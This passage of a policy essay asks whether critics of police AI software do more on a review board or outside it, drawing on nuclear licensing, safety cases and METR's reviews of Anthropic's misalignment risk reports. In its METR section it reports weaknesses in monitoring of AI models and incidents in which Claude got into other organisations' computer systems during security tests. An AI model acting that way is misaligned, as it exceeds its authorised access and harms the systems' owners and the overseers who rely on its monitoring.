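Real members don't vote independently, because they read the same application, hear the same presentation and often follow the chair. If all eight followed the chair on half of the applications and voted independently on the others, every figure in the table would halve. If they were instead split into two stable camps of four, her vote would decide every application.

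She can do far more by persuading the other members. Suppose each of the other eight would approve with probability 0.9, but the evidence she finds lowers that to 0.7. If she always votes against, the chance that at least five of them approve falls from 99.5% to 80.6%. That drop of about 19 percentage points is roughly 40 times the effect of her vote alone. A lone opponent must therefore work mainly through information, persuasion or a public record.

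Each added opponent lowers the board's approval rate by more than the one before. If each of the other members votes to approve with probability 0.7, the board approves 90% of applications with no opponents, 81% with one, 65% with two and 42% with three. If that probability is 0.9, the board still approves 89% with three opponents. A reformer who wants opponents to influence decisions through their votes needs three or four seats for them, as on San Diego's privacy board, and should expect more wrongful refusals.

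### Access, dissent, delay and veto

Access to test results should come before the opponent's other powers, because without it she has little to persuade anyone with. She also needs a right to ask questions and get answers before the vote, since a vendor can hand over everything in a form nobody has time to read. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that a company's ethics board could commission an outside audit, or hire a "red team" to attack a system and look for failures. A city could let its public defender order one such test for each high-risk application. She could choose to test recordings from noisy streets, for example, so that the board would no longer depend on what the vendor had thought to measure.

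A published minority report requires few resources and delays nobody, but it doesn't stop the software from going into use. It works best if the majority has to answer it. Seattle's council could ignore its working group's advice on licence plate records without giving a reason. If a board had to explain in writing why it rejected an objection, it would need to come up with a reason.

To give an objection time to affect the decision, the rules could let the opponent postpone a vote once per application, for 30 days, while the vendor answers a specific question. If a department would use the software for three years, even a 60-day delay would lose it only about 5% of the benefit, so a mistaken delay does much less damage than a mistaken refusal. AI companies have a stronger complaint, because a company that expects to replace a model after six months would lose a third of the time it has to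 sell that model if the vote were delayed by 60 days.

An opponent with a personal veto could stop a dangerous tool without persuading anyone else, but nobody could correct her mistakes. In the earlier hazard example, she would stop 240 safe systems if she vetoed everything she doubted, compared with 48 delays if the board checked her claims. A personal veto therefore makes sense only where missing a hazard is much worse than losing a tool, or where someone else can quickly overturn the veto.

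Kaminski and Malgieri note that Okidegbe has called for communities to have a veto over algorithms used in criminal justice. Sahoo and colleagues want a veto over the transfer of AI research to military and surveillance users, and they have written a sample charter for a university committee. Under the charter, the committee has three researchers, two specialists in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer, and blocking a transfer takes five of the eight votes. The committee has 30 days to decide, must explain its reasons in public and reviews every veto once a year. Researchers can appeal to another board.

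These are sensible limits, but the charter doesn't provide what the rest of the paper asks for. Sahoo and colleagues argue that affected communities should hold the veto themselves, yet the two community representatives would need three of the other six members to agree with them. If each of those six independently supported a veto 30% of the time, the representatives would get enough votes about a quarter of the time.

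The paper's mathematical model doesn't show that a veto would work either, because Sahoo and colleagues assume that everybody obeys. They estimate that a chain of six organisations can enforce only about 13% of its responsibility for harm without a veto, and 100% with one. Schuett and colleagues say more cautiously that an ethics board "might even be able to veto or at least delay" a deployment, depending on its power. A company that signs a contract to follow its board can often break the contract and pay compensation. A city that writes the board's power into an ordinance has a better chance of stopping the purchase.

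If a public defender on a board reviewing report-writing software had full access, could file a minority report that the board must answer, and could delay the decision once for a short time, she would probably have most of what a veto would give her, with fewer wrongful refusals. This assumes that some of her colleagues are open to persuasion. If they aren't, she needs a way to take the case to someone else, as three members of Zurich's animal research commission could.

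### Co-optation in the Tennessee Valley

The classic study of co-optation is the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. To win local support, the authority ran much of its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to an organisation of mostly better-off farmers. Selznick found that, under the influence of these partners, the authority sided with them against other federal farm agencies and gave up a policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs.

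Selznick distinguished this from formal co-optation, in which an organisation gives outsiders titles and responsibilities but keeps the power. The valley's local farmers' associations, which helped carry out the programme, were an example. His distinction suggests that a reserved seat may co-opt the wrong people. A public defender with one vote would share the blame for what the board approved, while the police union and the vendor, who could hinder the board's work without a seat, might get real concessions in private.

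One case study from the 1940s doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests what to look for. A board should publish its meetings with vendors and police as well as its votes. The opponent should keep her outside job, so that losing the seat would not leave her without an income, and her term should have a fixed end. A one-year term would make her harder to win over, but she would barely have learned to read a test report before it ended. Aytac's staggered terms partly solve this problem, because experienced members can teach new ones.

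### Obstruction and leaks

Vetoes, delays and questions need limits, because one member of a board of nine can use them to obstruct it, which she can't do just by always voting no. Sahoo and colleagues answer the charge of obstruction by saying that a delay of 30 to 60 days is short compared with research that takes years, but that is less reassuring for a product that a company will replace in months. A better answer is to let the majority end a delay as soon as the vendor has answered the question that caused it. This gives the opponent a reason to ask something precise and the vendor a reason to reply.

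Sahoo and colleagues also consider the danger of a hostile government taking over a veto and using it to suppress research it dislikes. They reply that the alternative is no restraint at all. That overstates the case for a veto, because the power to delay a deployment or dissent publicly would also restrain it and would be much less useful to a censor.

Vendors worry that an opponent on the board will leak, but the harm depends on what she sees. A competitor could use the vendor's source code, and a criminal could use instructions for getting round a model's safeguards, but a leaked error rate would mainly embarrass the vendor. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board could receive sensitive warnings from a company's employees, partly because the board is part of the company or under contract to it, so the information stays confidential. An opponent could read dangerous details on similar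 terms, and she would rarely need to take copies away.

A public defender has a harder problem, because she might promise the vendor confidentiality and then read about a fault that would help a client she has a duty to defend. Sending a colleague who takes no cases would not fully solve this, since the duty may extend to her whole office. It would be safer to agree, before she reads anything, that she will keep code and security details confidential but can use error rates and known faults. Prosecutors may have to disclose some of those faults to the defence anyway. A vendor that refused these terms would be asking the city to withhold evidence from people who could be jailed because of its software.

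### A board that looks fairer than it is

Okidegbe's warning about unearned trust applies to a reserved seat as much as to a public hearing. New York's highest court treated the varied membership of the state's forensic commission as a reason to uphold a rule that its defence members had probably opposed. Simonson cites the sociologist Tony Cheng, who studied meetings between police and residents and said they gave residents "input without influence". The meetings let the police say they had listened and left residents with less to complain about.

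A token seat can make the review worse. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company's other teams may check for risks less carefully if they rely on an ethics board to do it. Similarly, a police commander might assume that the public defender on the board would have spotted any danger to defendants, even though she had seen only a summary of the tests.

Simonson and Okidegbe would respond by giving affected people more power. That would reduce the gap between how the board looks and what it does, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because people may trust a decision even more when its opponents had a real vote and lost. The approval should therefore state how the opponent voted and which documents she was not allowed to read. The city could also keep a list of the conditions she asked for and which ones the board adopted. If the board had adopted none of them after two years, her office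 would have good grounds to give up the seat and say why.

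## Would an opponent do more from outside the board?

A public defender without a seat could oppose the police software as an intervenor. She would have no vote and would miss the board's discussions, but she could demand documents, question the vendor's witnesses and sue if the city approved the tool anyway. Opponents of nuclear power in the United States have used such rights for decades. Critics of AI companies mostly lack them, though some companies have started to let outsiders read their files.

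### Citizens against reactors

In the 1970s, an American electricity company needed one federal licence to build a reactor and another to run it. People whose interests the plant might affect could join a hearing before a licensing board, obtain documents and cross-examine witnesses. The board usually consisted of a lawyer and two technical experts.

By the time a hearing opened, the regulator's staff had usually settled their differences with the company and supported the licence. Ebbin and Kasper (1974), in *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, concluded that citizen groups were contesting a decision the company and the regulator had already largely made. The groups also could not use a hearing on one plant to attack the regulator's general safety standards, and the staff could leave problems shared by many plants for a separate proceeding.

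Intervening was also expensive. According to *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings*, an article from the mid-1970s, lawyers in a complicated case could cost over $100,000 and expert witnesses another $40,000 or $50,000, which together would be more than $800,000 today. In a 1975 case summarized in ELR's *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC*, the judges held that opponents could defeat a licence for a plant that met every regulation by showing that its remaining risks were unacceptable, but found that these opponents had not shown it. Chief Judge Bazelon added that such groups might be unable to pay for an adequate case.

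Close observers of the hearings disagreed about whether intervenors made reactors safer. In 1974, the panel that heard appeals from licensing boards wrote that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues. Cohen (1979), in a doctoral thesis on licensing cases since 1966, found that intervention greatly affected the licensing process and the cost of plants but was not linked to direct technical changes in the plants.

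There were exceptions. In 1971 the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan agreed to add cooling towers and cut radioactive releases if intervenors dropped their opposition. The company was losing money while the finished plant stood idle, so the intervenors could bargain for changes that the licensing board might never have ordered.

Delay may have had some safety benefit too. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors took longer to get a licence where the state government intervened more. Reactors that were licensed more slowly went on to have fewer low-level safety incidents, even after adjustment for their age and technical features. This is compatible with Cohen's result if companies used the extra time to improve construction or training rather than the design. But slow and fast projects may have differed in other ways, and a lower rate of minor incidents is only weak evidence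 of a lower risk of meltdown.

In January 1984, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing board turned down the Byron plant in Illinois, the first time the NRC had refused a company a reactor licence. Intervenors, including the local League of Women Voters, had questioned the quality of the construction work. An appeal panel told the board to hear more evidence about reinspections, and the board approved the plant that October. The intervenors still got a second, public examination of the work.

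### What the intervenors at Three Mile Island could not know

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows what outsiders can miss even when they have a right to documents. Intervenors had contested the plant's licence, partly because a plane might hit it. The accident began with a routine fault and got worse because a valve stuck open and operators cut back the emergency cooling water.

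Nearly the same thing had happened in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, but without serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer then wrote a memo urging it to send plants clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. The intervenors could have used the memo if they had known about it. One of the engineer's colleagues with a vote on the licence would have had a better chance of raising it.

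Two official inquiries wanted someone to argue the public's side more effectively. The president's commission, under John Kemeny, proposed an office of hearing counsel that would stay out of the regulator's private talks with applicants and then press safety questions at the hearing. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, called the hearings "a sham" as a public forum for resolving all safety issues. It recommended a publicly funded Office of Public Counsel and financial help for intervenors. Such an office would have resembled the consumer advocates who were then starting to argue over electricity prices.

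Congress created neither office. From the early 1980s it also barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from paying intervenors' costs, and in 2004 the NRC limited cross-examination by the parties to exceptional cases in most hearings. Intervenors can therefore lose rights without anyone being removed from a board.

### Asking a second team to argue that a system is unsafe

Reactor hearings began with the company's evidence that its plant was safe. In several British industries, companies organise such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to AI catastrophes. A developer would list the outcomes it must prevent, such as somebody stealing the model, and argue that each is unlikely enough.

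A developer can argue that an AI system is too weak to cause the harm in question, that controls such as monitoring would prevent the harm, or that the system behaves reliably even though it could do harm. If systems become too complicated for people to judge, the developer might instead rely on the assessment of a trustworthy AI adviser.

Suppose a vendor's safety case for software that drafts police reports claims that 2% of drafts attribute words to the wrong speaker and that officers catch 90% of these mistakes. In 50,000 reports, 100 mistakes would remain. A public defender could accept the first figure and dispute the second. If tired officers catch only half of the mistakes, 500 would remain. Because the vendor stated the two claims separately, she can see which one to test.

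A safety case can also end up only confirming what everyone already believes. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently produced a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the plane. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give the defence ministry independent advice, had supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

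Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for ways the aircraft could fail. Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that outside experts write a separate risk case. The two sides would answer each other over several rounds, and an evaluator would decide after reading both cases. They compare this process to putting the AI system "on trial". They also want regulators to give the outside experts funding that reactor intervenors never had, enough that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

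The outsiders would need different access for each kind of argument. They could test a claim that a model is weak by using the model, but they would have to know what the monitors look for to test a claim about monitoring. Like other paid advocates, they might exaggerate, so the evaluator would need access too.

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published example of an evaluator deciding on an AI system after reading both a safety case and an opposing risk case. The nearest thing may be the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The report gives METR's own assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. But METR was trying to estimate the risk, not to argue that it was high, and all four companies had agreed to take part.

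### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised much like a safety case. Eight claims support its conclusion about misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the assessment. METR reviewed it more independently in October, but Anthropic had no duty to act on METR's findings.

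Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or training justified the same confidence. A developer can't keep relying on limited capabilities as its models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

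For this review, METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A critic with only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

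METR had been more critical of an earlier report. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, so the public could see what METR had thought before the changes.

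On 15 October Anthropic offered METR much more, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported on a Ukrainian news site that six researchers had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto and said it would require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

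The first results, published on 5 November, show a drawback of greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, covers how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

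For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader power than it had described three weeks earlier. METR could state its main conclusions and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss, but readers often could not check the reasons for those conclusions.

Preparing files for outsiders can expose a problem before the outsiders read them. In July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling material for METR found transcripts the search had missed. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, and Anthropic then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts.

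But METR can't make Anthropic change a safeguard or hold back a model. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. SE Gyges also cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Those ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic in public. The lack of authority is a more serious weakness, and METR would still have it if its staff knew no one at the company.

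### Auditors whom the companies hire

More AI companies will soon have outside reviewers. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that covered internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in December that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

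An auditor hired by a company is at best independent. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but that doesn't make them opponents. QinetiQ's failure on the Nimrod shows that an independent reviewer may not even read the evidence.

A company can also replace an auditor it finds too strict. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer loses money if it underestimates a danger. The insurer would then have a reason to look for faults, but only those that lead to expensive claims. It would have little reason to worry about a man who spends a weekend in jail because software misquoted him, since he may never sue.

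### What Meta's Oversight Board can and can't force

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, gives outsiders power over some of the company's decisions. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), board member Suzanne Nossel draws on that experience to consider what AI oversight would need. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Meta has similarly bound itself by promising to obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law.

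The promise covers much less than Meta's policies as a whole. When the board recommends a policy change, Meta only has to reply. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, but it couldn't reverse them. Axon's ethics board was in a similar position when the company announced the Taser drones.

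The board has also had trouble getting facts. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, the company told it little about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. The board learned how large the programme was after a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to the press. This outside leak made the board more effective. It then said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and later reviewed the programme.

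Two other board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), ask in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* whether AI companies will learn from social media before or after a disaster. Board members have some interest in recommending their own kind of board. The Oversight Board is also an imperfect fit for AI releases, because it usually reviews what Meta has already done. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but an AI company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

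### One opponent inside and another outside

A public defender on the board sees the vendor's tests before the vote, while changes are still possible. In return, she may have to keep what she learns confidential, and her presence may make the approval look better than it deserves. An outside intervenor can campaign and sue without risking a seat, but may not know which document to ask for. The choice depends partly on the vendor and the board. An opponent would probably do more from outside if the vendor publishes its tests and the board always approves, but a seat is more useful if the tests are secret and some members are persuadable.

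An opponent who joins the board may not have to give up lawsuits completely. Brian Hofer sued Oakland over its licence plate readers while he was involved in the city's privacy commission. But a member who has read confidential files may be unable to use them in court, and the city's lawyers could fairly ask her to leave the room when the board discusses her lawsuit. It would be simpler to divide the work between two organisations, with the public defender's office holding the seat and a group such as EFF staying outside.

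The public defender on the board and EFF outside it would need a way to cooperate without leaking. METR listed the evidence it couldn't discuss, and the city could similarly publish the title and subject of every document its board received. EFF would then know that a test on noisy streets existed and could demand it. The public defender could check that the list was complete without revealing what any document said. If an intervenor at Three Mile Island had had a list of the manufacturer's safety memos, they would at least have known to ask about Davis-Besse.

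The city could also pay the outside group to write a risk case. The writers would get the test results when the application arrived, not after staff had negotiated with the vendor, and the board would have to answer their main objections in writing. If a commission like Meta's were reviewing a company's model, it could hire the writers itself so that the company didn't choose the critic.

An article in Just Security proposes going beyond two bodies, with a mix of oversight boards, campaigning watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils, all independent of governments and companies. Several bodies are harder to co-opt than one, but each might assume that another had checked the tests, as QinetiQ's clients did. A city that can afford only one thorough investigation should fund it before creating a second committee.
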